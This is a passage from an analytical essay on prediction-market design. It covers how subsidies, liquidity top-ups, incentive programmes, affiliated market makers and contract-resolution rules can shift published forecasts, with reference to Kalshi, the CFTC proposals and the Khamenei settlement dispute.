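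The opening price affects the forecast more as *b* rises. If every trader thinks the chance is 80% and the market opens at 50%, the published forecast ends up below their estimate by 0.2 percentage points at *b* = 10, 2.1 points at *b* = 100 and 13.3 points at *b* = 1,000. The bias is nearly proportional to *b* at first, then grows more slowly. At *b* = 1,000 the forecast is 66.7%, and the opening price matters as much as all the traders put together. The traders can see that the contract is cheap, but they don't correct the price because they already hold as much risk as they want.

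The bias depends on the size of *b* relative to the traders' total risk tolerance. Even a generous subsidy would have little effect on the final price in an election market with thousands of traders, but it could largely determine it in a market with a dozen, and quiet markets most need a subsidy. Dudík and colleagues suggest setting *b* in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend, which keeps the bias roughly constant as a market grows. The model probably overstates the problem in markets that attract a few rich and confident traders, since someone who didn't mind risk would keep buying until the price reached 80%. It may also understate the problem, because it assumes that traders' beliefs are fixed. If traders learn from the price, a low opening price could also lower their own estimates.

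An operator could use the opening price to steer the forecast without anyone placing a suspicious order. If the operator opens the market at 20% with *b* = 1,000, the forecast settles at 50%, 30 points below what every trader believes. If the traders' 80% is right, the operator loses $639 on average, compared with $149 after a 50% opening. The extra $490 is a small expense for a sponsor who wants the stadium to look doubtful.

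An honest operator also has a reason to put its opinion into the price. Hanson shows that the operator's expected loss is smallest if the market opens at the operator's own belief. If the operator thinks a stadium has a 10% chance, opening at 50% means paying traders to move the price to where the operator already thinks it should be. So an operator who is only trying to save money gives its own opinion a weight of *b* in the published forecast. This isn't manipulation by the intent test, but readers who take the price for the traders' view will be mistaken, because it also includes the operator's.

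Opening at even prices treats YES and NO alike, but the opening price of YES then depends on how the operator lists the outcomes. Suppose the operator splits NO into three outcomes: the council rejects the stadium, postpones the vote or refers it to a committee. YES then opens at 25% instead of 50%. If the traders still believe YES has an 80% chance and think the other three outcomes are equally likely, then at *b* = 1,000 the price of YES settles at 53.6% instead of 66.7%.

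The operator also chooses whether to run one LMSR across all the outcomes or a separate yes-or-no market for each. Dudík and colleagues found that separate markets have at least as much bias at the same *b*, and up to about twice as much. If the operator lowers *b* in the separate markets until the biases match, the numbers of trades the two designs need to reach a given accuracy are within a factor of two of each other. But the separate markets always put more of the operator's money at risk. With 20 candidates, the operator's worst-case loss is $300 in a single LMSR at *b* = 100 and at least $693 in separate markets with the same bias.

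### Why not make *b* tiny?

Making *b* smaller reduces bias but makes the price jump around more. In the model, a trader with risk tolerance *τ* who arrives with no contracts moves the market's log-odds a fraction *τ*/(*τ* + *b*) of the way to her own belief. If her tolerance is 100, that is 91% of the way at *b* = 10 and 9% at *b* = 1,000. A small *b* works well when traders agree, because the first one or two trades move the price nearly all the way to their shared belief. If they disagree, the price mostly reflects the last trader's belief, and it keeps jumping until many rounds of small trades have moved the contracts to the people who value them most.

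Dudík and colleagues show that each trade shrinks the error by a steady proportion, which is smaller when *b* is smaller. They also simulated a market in which ten traders bet on five outcomes, one of which had a 92% chance, with a randomly chosen trader buying or selling at each step. Their formula implies that each trade in this market should shrink the squared gap between the current price and the settling price by roughly 2% at *b* = 0.1 and 0.2% at *b* = 0.01. These values of *b* are small because the ten traders' total risk tolerance was only 10. In short runs of the simulation, larger values of *b* gave forecasts closer to the price that traders would have reached among themselves, but smaller values did better in longer runs.

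The best *b* depends on how much trading the operator expects. A market on next week's council vote may need a larger *b* than a market that will run for a year with the same traders. The operator therefore has a legitimate reason to choose almost any value, which makes it hard for outsiders to object to the choice afterwards.

### Adding money to a market that is already open

Operators don't always know at the start how popular a question will be. If it attracts more traders than expected, it makes sense to raise *b*. Doing this carelessly changes the forecast even though nothing has happened.

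Suppose a yes-or-no market opened at 50% with *b* = 100, and traders have since bought 138.6 more YES contracts than NO. The log-odds are 138.6/100 = 1.386, so the price is 80%. The operator then doubles *b* to 200 and changes nothing else. The log-odds become 138.6/200 = 0.693, and the price drops to 66.7%. A reader who saw the price fall 13 points would assume that somebody had learned something, even though there was no news and nobody traded.

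The traders will then buy YES again, bringing the price part of the way back. If they are the traders from the earlier example, who all believe the probability is 80% and have a total tolerance of 1,000, the price will settle at 76%. Anyone who knew about the change beforehand could have sold a few contracts at about 80 cents and bought them back at about 67, making 13 cents on each without knowing anything about the stadium.

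The operator can fix this by treating the current price as a new opening price. The program then starts from log-odds of 1.386 and adds 1/200 for each further contract it sells, instead of recalculating from the old sales total. The price stays at 80% until someone trades, and after that it takes twice as many contracts to move it as before. Hanson's version of the price formula already includes a constant for each outcome, so the operator only has to choose new constants that cancel the jump.

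The same mistake is possible with Manifold's program, which in the earlier example held 60 YES and 40 NO and quoted a price of 40%. If the operator adds 100 of each, the program holds 160 YES and 140 NO, and the price rises to 140/300, or 46.7%. Adding 150 YES and 100 NO would keep the price at 40%.

But keeping the price steady can cost more. In the LMSR example, the operator's maximum loss was originally $69. It rises to $128 after the careless top-up and $230 after the careful one. The careful operator loses the most if the price climbs to 80%, the operator doubles the market's depth there, informed traders buy NO cheaply, and the event then doesn't happen. An operator on a tight budget therefore has some reason to prefer the careless top-up, even though it misleads readers.

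A top-up that doesn't move the current price still affects later prices, because it gives extra weight to the price at the time the operator added the money. Suppose a market opened at 50% with *b* = 100 and now stands at 40%. The operator raises *b* to 1,000 without moving the price, and then news convinces every trader that the chance is 80%. With the traders from the earlier example, the price settles at 62.5%. Without the top-up, it would have reached 77.9%. An operator who likes the current price can therefore help keep later prices close to it by adding money at that moment.

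This would be very hard to detect from a single case, because a good operator would also add liquidity to a market that has become popular. A schedule published in advance would remove most of the suspicion. For example, the operator could promise to raise *b* whenever the number of active traders doubles, and always at the current price. The operator would still have some influence on the forecast, but could no longer choose a moment when it liked the price.

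### Do better-funded markets forecast better?

The theory gives reasons to expect both. A larger *b* pays for more research and dampens the effect of careless trades, but it also ties the forecast more closely to the opening price. Dudík and colleagues' simulations can't settle the matter because they give each trader a fixed belief. They measure how a large *b* harms the price and helps convergence, but they leave out the extra research that a larger reward might prompt, which is the main benefit Hanson hoped to buy.

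Paul Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) examined sports and financial contracts on the TradeSports exchange and found that liquidity did not bring prices closer to outcomes and was sometimes associated with larger errors. Tetlock suggested that people who left standing offers were naive about what other traders knew, so their offers absorbed informed orders and slowed the price's response to news. An LMSR is an extreme version of such a trader, because it adjusts its price by the same formula however much the buyer knows.

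In the Manifold experiment described earlier, however, prices recovered better from random bets in markets with more traders and more activity. This doesn't show that a subsidy would have the same effect. Those markets may have recovered better because many people cared about the question and would have traded without any money from the operator.

The same problem affects most comparisons between liquid and illiquid markets. Popular questions attract liquidity, but they also attract journalists, pollsters and professional gamblers, and some are easier to forecast than others. Hanson's 2007 paper cites play-money markets that forecast film revenues well, and the Hollywood Stock Exchange used automated market makers to get people speculating on thousands of films and stars. This shows that automated market makers can coexist with good forecasts. To find out whether the subsidy helped, an operator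 would have to choose at random which questions get a larger *b*, then compare their accuracy with that of the rest. Platforms with thousands of similar questions could do this fairly cheaply.

For now, I think an operator can reasonably say that a subsidy makes trading possible in markets that would otherwise be empty. The claim that more money always improves the forecast has much weaker support.

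### Paying other people to trade

Exchanges with order books mostly subsidise outside traders instead of running an LMSR. They may pay market makers a fixed sum for keeping quotes on the book, refund part of their fees, or give a bonus to anyone who trades more than a certain amount.

A human market maker's big advantage over an LMSR is that it can change its mind and move its quotes when it sees news or notices that informed people are trading against it. But its opinion still affects the price. In the model above, a market maker who believes 50% and has a risk tolerance of 1,000 would pull the price exactly as far as an LMSR that opened at 50% with *b* = 1,000. Paying someone to take more risk gives their opinion more weight. This is less worrying if several firms compete for the payments and all of them lose money when they are wrong.

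Covering market makers' losses is more worrying, because a market maker who can't lose has no reason to find out whether its quotes are any good. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that CFTC staff warned in August 2026 that guaranteeing net profits or covering losses may encourage artificial or manipulative trading. Pay that exceeds what a programme reasonably needs, or that has no reasonable limit, is also likely to raise concerns. An LMSR would be unusual among subsidies because its limit is built into the formula.

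The effect of a reward also depends on which side receives it. If an exchange paid traders 2 cents for each YES share they bought, they would be willing to pay about 2 cents more per share, and the price would rise by up to that amount. Paying the same reward on both sides avoids this, so it is useful here too to check whether the rule stays the same when YES and NO are swapped.

Rewards for volume create a different problem, because they can encourage wash trading. Suppose an exchange pays a $1,000 bonus to anyone who trades 50,000 contracts in a month, and a trader has reached 49,000 on the last day. She could arrange to buy 1,000 contracts from a friend and sell them straight back. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’* that the advisory specifically warns that steep tiers and threshold bonuses encourage this. Wash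 trades needn't move the price much, but they make it look as if a lot of money supports it, so a news site might trust the forecast more than it should. The advisory recommends that exchanges work out what behaviour each reward encourages and watch for it, for example by looking closely at trading near a bonus threshold.

An exchange can also subsidize market makers by giving them a trading advantage instead of money. In 2025 the exchange Crypto.com submitted a rule to the CFTC that would delay most traders' orders by three seconds while letting market makers trade in real time. O'Boyle explains that the rule was meant to stop courtsiding, in which someone at a sports event bets before the news reaches everyone else. A delay like this protects market makers, so they can offer better prices. But it does so by slowing traders who have the newest information, as well as those who are just quick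 to understand what they have seen on television. The 2026 advisory tells exchanges not to create unequal trading conditions through selective perks such as faster market data.

The advisory also objects to rewards that depend on luck. Kalshi has advertised a bonus of "up to $500" whose size is determined by chance. That kind of promotion probably has little effect on any particular price. The CFTC staff's concern is fairness, because exchanges must give traders impartial access.

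The operator also chooses which contracts get the money. Under an LMSR, an operator who sets *b* at 1,000 for one question and 100 for another pays ten times as much for information about the first. Exchanges make the same choice when they decide which contracts a reward scheme covers. Volume bonuses tend to favour contracts that are already busy, while payments for keeping quotes on quiet contracts can help those that independent market makers neglect.

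Selective funding can mislead people even if nobody distorts a price. Suppose a stadium developer pays for ample liquidity in a market on whether the stadium will create 1,000 jobs, while a market on whether it will go over budget gets no funding. The first produces a steady, quotable forecast, and the second has a wide spread and a few stale trades. None of the definitions of manipulation discussed earlier clearly covers this, because nobody pushed a price. It seems closer to a newspaper deciding which stories to investigate. I'd want the operator to publish how much it spends on each question and who provided the money.

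Public information about payments for liquidity is patchy. Chmiel (2026) notes in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* that DraftKings Exchange had posted its fees but that public details of its market-maker programme were limited. Under the advisory, an exchange's filing should give the programme's purpose, its duration, the contracts it covers, what participants must do, who is eligible and what they receive. The exchange must also publish the non-confidential parts on its website. Programmes that benefit a market maker affiliated with the exchange get extra scrutiny because of the conflict of interest.

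The advisory is staff guidance and says it creates no new obligations, but it recommended that exchanges review their programmes and file relevant amendments by September 14. On December 3 the CFTC proposed rules that include standards for incentive programmes, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

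The advisory's treatment of changes may be its most useful part for limiting steering. Larsen and colleagues report that an exchange must make a new filing if it materially changes the rewards, the eligibility rules or the list of contracts covered, and that it shouldn't reserve the right to make such changes on its own. Each new filing starts a review of ten business days. An exchange that follows this procedure can't respond to a jump in the stadium price on Monday by starting a new reward for quotes on that contract on Tuesday, and the council might vote before the review ends.

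## May an operator trade in its own market?

The company that owns the Kalshi exchange also owns a market maker, Kalshi Trading, which buys and sells contracts there. Some customers who thought they were betting against each other were therefore betting against Kalshi Trading, and several groups of them have sued.

Crystal Pelayo and six other customers sued Kalshi in a New York federal court in November 2025 (*Complaint—Class Action*, 2025). According to Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Hit With Nationwide Class Action Over Illegal Sports Betting*, they accuse Kalshi of running an unlicensed gambling platform and misleading people into expecting fairer odds than a sportsbook gives. They wrote that customers "also bet against the House", as O'Boyle (2025) reports in *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*. Yee's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) and Golan's *Class Action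 Complaint* (2026) also name Kalshi Trading as a defendant.

The *Class Action Complaint* (Hallman, Kravetz and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Kalshi executive, Sara Slane, as saying "we are not the house" and "We don't win by people losing." It alleges in response that when too few customers want one side of a bet, Kalshi or an affiliate takes that side and keeps the money if the customer loses. Suppose a customer buys 100 YES contracts on a football team to win, at 60 cents each. If Kalshi Trading sold them and the team loses, Kalshi's group keeps the $60, whereas Kalshi earns only its fee if another customer sold them. One plaintiff, Abhijn Gutta, reports joining Kalshi because a peer-to-peer exchange seemed to offer better chances than a sportsbook.

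Luana Lopes Lara, a co-founder of Kalshi, answered the Pelayo suit on X. She acknowledged that Kalshi Trading is an affiliate and called the arrangement common and regulated, especially for new products. She said the affiliate works as a separate team and gets no preferential access or treatment that would give it an advantage. She also said it was "not profitable" and accounted for less than 6% of the market-making volume in sports contracts that November, which O'Boyle puts at about $310 million.

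Both sides are partly right about the house. A market maker that buys 100 YES contracts at 54 cents and sells 100 at 56 makes $2 whoever wins the game, so it has no stake in the result. But if customers only want to buy YES, it sells 100 at 56 and buys none, so it gains when they lose. Slane's statement is true only in the first case. Unlike a traditional sportsbook, though, Kalshi Trading doesn't take the other side of every customer bet.

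O'Boyle points out that Lopes Lara didn't say whether "not profitable" included salaries, and that Kalshi's regulatory filings describe the unit's purpose as seeking profit. Lopes Lara also gave no figure for contracts outside sports, where volume is usually lower and exchanges need a market maker more. Kalshi Trading could easily have a small share of the market on a big football game and provide most of the quotes on an obscure question about Congress.

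An affiliate that loses money still moves prices, so whether it profits is the wrong question for anyone who uses the price as a forecast. An affiliate whose parent tolerates its losses can keep a price wrong for longer than an independent firm could.

The affiliate's share of quotes in each contract matters more. On October 9, 2026, the CFTC proposed to define event contracts as swaps, a type of derivative it regulates, and issued a separate rule that excludes casino-style gambling from the definition. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Line Between a Market and a House*, reads the two documents as distinguishing a market from a house by who sets the price. If that is the line, an exchange could be a market in its busy contracts and closer to a house in those where only its affiliate quotes.

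### The CFTC's case for allowing it

The CFTC had already addressed affiliated trading in a proposal on conflicts and affiliations released on July 30, 2026. It counted about eight exchanges with affiliated market makers among the 27 it has licensed as designated contract markets. The proposal would prohibit an exchange's affiliates from trading on it for their own account, except for market makers that meet certain conditions.

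It gives three reasons for concern, starting with the terms of trade. If an exchange's affiliate trades on the exchange, any favour it receives in data speed or order priority turns directly into profit. Suppose the city council approves the stadium while someone is still offering 20 contracts at 42 cents. A firm that learns of the vote a second before everyone else can buy them all and make 58 cents on each.

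The exchange also holds private information about orders and who placed them. Ordinary brokers would find it useful, but a firm trading for itself can profit from it immediately. The CFTC doubts that internal barriers are enough, because the exchange has a reason to tolerate leaks and its affiliate has a reason to exploit them.

Finally, the exchange has a conflict of interest because it has to police its own affiliate. The conflict is worse if the same group owns the clearing house, which decides how much money traders must put up and when to close out their positions. It is worst where the affiliate supplies most of the liquidity, since punishing the affiliate might shut down the market.

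The CFTC's proposal is about fairness to other traders. The agency worries that an affiliate will use its advantages to take their money, so it proposes to limit the kinds of trading that would make this possible. The proposal mostly doesn't address an operator that is willing to lose money to steer a forecast.

The exception exists because new exchanges struggle to get started. Independent market makers don't want to commit money until there is enough trading, and traders don't come until somebody is quoting prices. An affiliate can quote prices first because its owners benefit if the exchange succeeds. Prediction markets face this difficulty again with each batch of small, short-lived contracts, so the CFTC proposes a permanent exception instead of one that ends after a launch period.

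The derivatives exchange operators CME and Cboe objected to affiliated trading in 2023, when CFTC staff first asked for views on affiliates. CME described an "inherent and stark conflict" when a firm trades for itself on its affiliate's exchange, and wanted "stringent restrictions" on any exchange that allows it. Cboe questioned whether an exchange needs an affiliated market maker on an ongoing basis, since it can pay outsiders to quote instead. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation*, arguing that no safeguards could deal with the conflicts and that the CFTC should ban affiliates, including brokers.

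CME's letter treated brokers, who act for customers, as a much smaller problem than firms trading for themselves. CME has an interest in that view because it co-owns a broker that won approval in October 2024. But the distinction is sensible, and the CFTC adopted it.

Cboe's objection is harder to answer. The CFTC replies that paying outsiders is not a perfect substitute on an unproven exchange or across thousands of thinly traded contracts. That is plausible, since a firm that expects one trade a week on the stadium contract may want more money for quoting it than the exchange would ever earn, but it is still a guess about costs. The proposal asks exchanges to say which products their affiliates trade and what share of the liquidity they provide. The answers would show whether affiliates serve the neglected contracts or mainly trade the popular ones.

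### What an affiliate would have to do

The proposal separates bona fide market making from directional trading, or betting on one outcome. An affiliate that makes markets in only a few products would have to follow the rules in all of its trading and stop if it no longer met any of the conditions.

The affiliate would have to continuously quote buy and sell prices in each product it covers. Its agreement with the exchange would set minimum quoting hours and a maximum spread, and forbid directional positions except in connection with its duty to quote both sides. The CFTC left the hours and spreads to each exchange, subject to CFTC review, because the products differ so much.

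The exchange would also have to fill the affiliate's orders last at each price, even if the affiliate placed them first. If the affiliate offers 100 contracts at 56 cents and an outsider later offers 30 at the same price, a customer who orders 50 would buy the outsider's 30 and then 20 from the affiliate. The CFTC expects this rule to limit the affiliate's role automatically, because the affiliate would get less business as outsiders arrived.

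That works less well than it sounds, because the affiliate goes last only among offers at the same price and can get back to the front by offering at 55. The customer saves a cent, but an affiliate willing to accept smaller profits never has to let other traders go first.

The rule may also miss trades that don't use an order book. Kalshi sells "combos", which pay only if several events all happen. A customer asks for a price on a combo and market makers respond, so there is no queue of standing orders in which the affiliate could go last. Hallman and colleagues say that Kalshi can offer combos only if a market maker is willing to take the other side. The CFTC asks whether its rule would work for these trades.

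An independent firm would monitor the affiliate's finances, review how the exchange handles its conflicts of interest, and certify each year that the affiliate and the exchange were following the rules. The law firm Willkie notes that the financial checks come from a regulation meant for brokers who hold customers' money, which an affiliate trading for itself doesn't do. The annual certificate seems more useful than the financial checks, but its value will depend on whether the independent firm looks at individual quotes.

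Customers would have to see a notice about the affiliate before their first order in each trading session. The notice would have to explain in plain language how the affiliate is related to the exchange and what restrictions it trades under, without sending them to another page. The CFTC considered requiring only one notice, when a customer opens an account, but thought people most need to know about the affiliate when they are about to trade. People who only read the price on a news site wouldn't see the notice, because they never place an order.

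Exchanges would also have to offer outside firms incentives at least as good as the affiliate's, and to keep their systems and offices separate from the affiliate's. They could share only administrative staff and some technology staff with it.

Another possible condition is a cap on the affiliate's position. The CFTC considered requiring affiliates to end each trading period close to even, but decided against it because suitable limits would vary between products and an honest market maker can end up with a large position. For example, the LMSR sets prices by a formula that doesn't depend on any forecast of the outcome, yet when traders push its price from 50% to 80% at *b* = 100, it has sold 138.6 more YES contracts than NO. A strict cap would force a market maker to stop selling when customers most wanted to buy.

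The CFTC also declined to cap the affiliate's share of trading, reasoning that filling the affiliate's orders last would have much the same effect with less paperwork. It concedes that filling them last has no effect when the affiliate is the only firm quoting, and asks whether the other conditions would be enough in that case.

Without numerical limits, somebody has to judge whether a position is directional. When the proposal came out, *CFTC Rule Proposal* (O'Boyle, 2026) noted that it was unclear how the CFTC would enforce this part. It is also unclear which firms count as affiliates. The proposed test is control, not a fixed percentage, so a firm with a large minority stake might escape the rules while sharing in the exchange's profits. The trading firm Susquehanna, for example, makes markets on the exchange Rothera and owns 45% of it through a joint venture.

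Much of this could still change. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) counted 77 numbered questions in the proposal, some of which raise outright bans or lighter rules as alternatives. Comments were due on October 5, 2026.

### Moving the price without trading

Suppose outsiders are bidding 40 cents for the stadium contract and asking 60, and the exchange publishes the midpoint as its forecast, 50%. The affiliate then bids 54 and asks 56. These are now the best quotes, so the published forecast rises to 55% even though nobody has traded.

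The affiliate has met the main conditions. It is quoting both sides, its spread is a tenth of the outsiders', and it has no position at all. The rule that it must go last doesn't matter because nobody else is quoting at 54 or 56. With the same two-cent spread, it could have chosen almost any forecast between the outsiders' quotes:

| Affiliate's bid and ask | Published midpoint |
|---|---|
| No quotes | 50 |
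| 40 and 42 | 41 |
| 44 and 46 | 45 |
| 49 and 51 | 50 |
| 54 and 56 | 55 |
| 58 and 60 | 59 |

A cap on positions wouldn't have prevented any of this, and neither would a cap on volume.

In the affiliate's defence, the original 50 was a weak forecast. Outsiders who bid 40 and ask 60 have shown only that none of them wants to sell below 60 or buy above 40. The affiliate may have read the council's minutes and concluded that the chance is 55%. If so, its quotes have improved both the forecast and the terms for customers. But readers will assume the 55% is the traders' opinion when it is the exchange's.

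Traders who think the price is too high can sell to the affiliate at 54 cents. If the true chance is 50%, the affiliate loses an average of 4 cents on each contract it buys. Buying 1,000 contracts to keep its bid at 54 would cost it an expected $40, which is very little for raising a forecast that local newspapers quote by five points. A trader who sold it all 1,000 would have to put up $460 for an expected profit of $40, and would lose the $460 if the council said yes.

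The affiliate's response to these sales would be informative. A market maker that has just bought 500 YES contracts normally lowers its quotes, because the sellers may know something and because it wants to attract buyers for the contracts it holds. An affiliate that stays at 54 after buying 1,000 looks as though it is defending a price, though it could argue that it bought them all under its duty to quote, which the proposal allows. The independent firm could check the exchange's order records for this pattern without guessing anyone's motives. It could also check, over several hundred contracts, whether the affiliate's quotes tend to be above the outsiders' midpoint on questions where the exchange or a sponsor would like a high number.

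A stricter rule would require the affiliate to centre its quotes on the outsiders' midpoint. Quotes of 49 and 51 would give customers the same two-cent spread and leave the forecast at 50. But then any outsider could move the affiliate's quotes. If the person asking 60 raised the offer to 70, the midpoint would rise to 55 and the affiliate would have to raise its quotes by the same amount. The affiliate would also have to keep selling at 51 after learning that the council had approved the stadium.

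It would be simpler to leave the affiliate's quotes out of the published forecast while still letting customers trade on them. The exchange would then show 50, or better, "between 40 and 60". It would have nothing to show on many quiet contracts. A blank forecast would be awkward for an exchange that sells itself as a source of forecasts, but accurate, since outsiders had offered no opinion.

### Do traders push the price back?

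A misplaced quote would do little harm if other traders corrected it within minutes, as many economists have expected them to. In an experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them around 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold found effects that were still visible after 60 days, and they suggest why their results were so different from Camerer's. Racetrack bettors see similar races every day and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, so they recognise a strange price. Manifold's users were betting on one-off questions. The Manifold bets also stayed in place, while Camerer withdrew his.

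The Manifold experiment is good evidence because Rasooly and Rozzi could compare the markets they had pushed with those they had left alone, using about 600,000 hourly prices collected over 30 days. After an ordinary attempt at manipulation, such as the FDP's in Berlin, nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in markets where users bet a currency they could exchange for dollars. Prices again moved part of the way back, but the average in the markets pushed up always stayed above the average in those pushed down.

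These trades pushed prices by 5 percentage points, the same size as the affiliate's move from 50 to 55. The comparison isn't exact, because the experimenters bought contracts and the affiliate only posted quotes. If the affiliate withdrew its quotes after ten minutes, Camerer's result might be the better guide. But an affiliate with a duty to quote continuously would be quoting every day, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once.

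Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea are more optimistic about manipulators in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). They argue that someone who trades at the wrong price can expect to lose money, and that the prospect of winning it gives other people a reason to study the question. In their model, traders know that a manipulator may be present and which way she probably leans, but not the exact price she wants. The traders allow for her average lean, so it doesn't affect the price. Their uncertainty about her target makes information more valuable, so more of them acquire it, and the price can become more accurate than it would be without her.

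How well this works depends on how much the manipulator loses. Suppose the Manifold program from earlier has 60 YES and 40 NO contracts, which makes the price 40 cents, and that 40% is the correct probability. Pushing the price to 45 cents costs about $4.31 and buys 10.15 YES contracts, which are worth $4.06 on average. The manipulator's expected loss is 25 cents, and that is the most anyone can expect to make by pushing the price back. Pushing the price from 40 to 70 cents costs about $34.83 and has an expected loss of about $9.73, so a push six times as large offers nearly 40 times the reward for correcting it. Few people will research a council vote to make 25 cents, so a patient manipulator should prefer small pushes, where Hanson and Oprea's argument is weakest.

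This may partly explain why the Manifold pushes lasted. The experiment doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea, though, because it measured what happened after single, unexpected bets, while their model is about markets where traders know that a manipulator may be present and have time to prepare. The Manifold markets with more traders did resist better, as Hanson and Oprea's argument would suggest.

Applying the argument to an exchange's affiliate raises a more basic difficulty. Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model in which competing market makers set the price at their best estimate, given the orders they see. The manipulator is just one of the traders whose orders they have to interpret. If the affiliate is the only market maker and also has an agenda, no independent market maker is left to interpret the orders. Informed traders can still bet against the affiliate, but only on its terms and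 on its owner's exchange.

Their argument does support telling traders more about the affiliate than the CFTC proposes. Traders who know only that an affiliate exists can be suspicious of a price. If they could also see which quotes were the affiliate's and how large a position it held, they could work out how far to discount that price. But they could also use this information against the affiliate. If everyone can see that it needs to sell 1,000 YES contracts, they will wait for it to lower its price, and it will probably quote wider spreads to protect itself.

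If the affiliate can't sell those contracts, it will still hold them when the council votes, and will collect $1,000 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO. If the council approves the stadium subject to conditions, the affiliate's sister company may have to decide whether that counts as YES or NO.

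## Who decides what a forecast was about?

Suppose the council might approve the stadium but require the developer to pay for a new road. Traders know that the exchange would then have to rule on the contract, so they must forecast both the council's vote and the exchange's ruling.

Say there is a 50% chance of outright approval, 30% of rejection and 20% of conditional approval. If traders think the exchange is equally likely to rule either way on a conditional approval, a YES contract is worth 50 + 10 = 60 cents. The exchange then posts a clarification (a notice explaining how it will read the contract) saying that conditional approval counts as YES. The contract is now worth 70 cents, although nothing has happened at the council.

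| How traders expect the exchange to treat conditional approval | Fair price of YES |
|---|---|
| It is equally likely to rule YES or NO | 60 cents |
| It counts as YES | 70 cents |
| It counts as NO | 50 cents |
| Everyone gets the last traded price | 62.5 cents |

In the last row, neither side wins. If the price is *p*, a YES contract has a 50% chance of paying $1 and a 20% chance of paying *p*, so *p* = 0.5 + 0.2*p*, which gives 62.5 cents. This price matches the chance of outright approval if the council gives a clear answer. The traders' beliefs about the council are the same in all four rows.

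A news site will probably report a price rise from 60 to 70 as a sign that the stadium has become more likely. An operator who wanted that headline could get it with one notice, without trading or spending money. Anyone who heard about the notice an hour early could buy at 60 and sell at 70. Checking calibration wouldn't expose any of this, because if the exchange keeps its word, contracts like this one will pay out 70% of the time. The forecast is accurate, but for a different question from the one readers have in mind.

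### Kalshi's contracts on Khamenei

In January 2026, Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with separate contracts for departure before March 1, April 1 and later dates. On February 28, US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader. Two customers, Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, sued Kalshi five days later. According to the *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026), the summary on the trading page said simply that the market would resolve to YES if Khamenei left office before the deadline.

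The newsletter post *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* quotes an exception for death in the fuller terms. If Khamenei left office solely because he had died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last traded price before his death. Kalshi could set this rule aside if it decided "at its sole discretion" that the price was unfair, and its Outcome Review Committee would then choose the payout.

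Kalshi applied the rule by treating the first strike, at 1:14 a.m. Eastern time, as the time of death. Another customer, Itay Golan, had paid about $575 for 1,436 YES contracts with the April deadline. He received 29 cents per contract, or $416, instead of the $1,436 he expected. The *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026) calls Kalshi's explanations contradictory, partly because Kalshi also told him that the price at 1:14 a.m. was 2 cents. That was probably the price of the March 1 contract, since the newsletter post gives 2% as Kalshi's last price for a departure by the end of February.

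Polymarket had a similar market on its offshore exchange and ruled YES. A bet on a departure by the end of February paid a dollar per contract there and about 2 cents on Kalshi. Comparing prices on two exchanges helped show what the FDP's supporters had done in Berlin, but such a comparison only works if both exchanges would rule the same way.

It is hard to say what Kalshi's price was a forecast of. Let *a* be the chance that Khamenei leaves office alive before the deadline, and *d* the chance that he dies in office first. Under the full terms, the fair price satisfies *p* = *a* + *dp*, so *p* = *a*/(1 − *d*). A trader who had read only the title would value the contract at *a* + *d*. If traders had read the terms, a price of 29 cents could therefore mean a 23% chance of leaving alive and a 20% chance of dying, but if they had read only the title, it could mean a 4% chance of leaving alive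 and a 25% chance of dying. If everybody were certain he would die in office before the deadline, the first equation would become *p* = *p*, and any price would be consistent with the terms.

Unconfirmed reports of Khamenei's death circulated all morning on February 28. Kalshi kept featuring the market on its site and app, and twice posted clarifications. At 2:51 p.m., Gliksman bought 781 YES contracts with the March 1 deadline at about 6.4 cents each. Kalshi stopped trading eight minutes later. By then, a contract that paid a dollar on Khamenei's death should have cost far more. The low price suggests that Gliksman was forecasting the news while the traders selling to him were forecasting how Kalshi would rule.

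Risch and Gliksman want the full dollar. They allege that Kalshi left the death exception in the fine print and added a prominent warning only after the strikes began. They also say its official account promoted the market that day by posting that the odds had "surged to 68%".

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the settlement on X on the evening of February 28, before anyone sued. He wrote that the company doesn't list markets directly tied to death and designs its rules so that people can't profit from a death. He argued that the question was worth asking because rulers can lose power without dying, as had just happened in Venezuela. He said the payout rule was clear, but conceded that Kalshi could do more to show people the rules. Circlo reports that Kalshi responded to the lawsuit by saying it hadn't deviated from its market rules.

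Kalshi also refunded all fees and promised to make up the difference for anyone who had bought after the death at more than the settlement price. If that price was 2 cents, Gliksman would have received roughly $34 in addition to the settlement payout for those 781 contracts and broken even. Mansour said that nobody would lose a dollar, but under the plan he described, someone who had paid 40 cents before the strikes and received 29 would still have lost 11 cents a contract.

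According to the times in the complaint, Kalshi closed the market seven hours after halting trading. The trade publication InGame puts the gap at roughly 19 hours and describes the process as improvised in public. Two days later, Kalshi filed an amendment to add the death exception to its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

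If the exception was in the terms from the start, Kalshi did fairly well on the test of keeping to an announced rule. It did worse on the deception test, because the contract's title and summary were misleading and Kalshi kept promoting the contract while people misread it. None of this shows that Kalshi wanted the price to be high or low. But people's misunderstanding may have raised the price that the payout depended on, and so changed what everyone received.

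### Zelensky's suit

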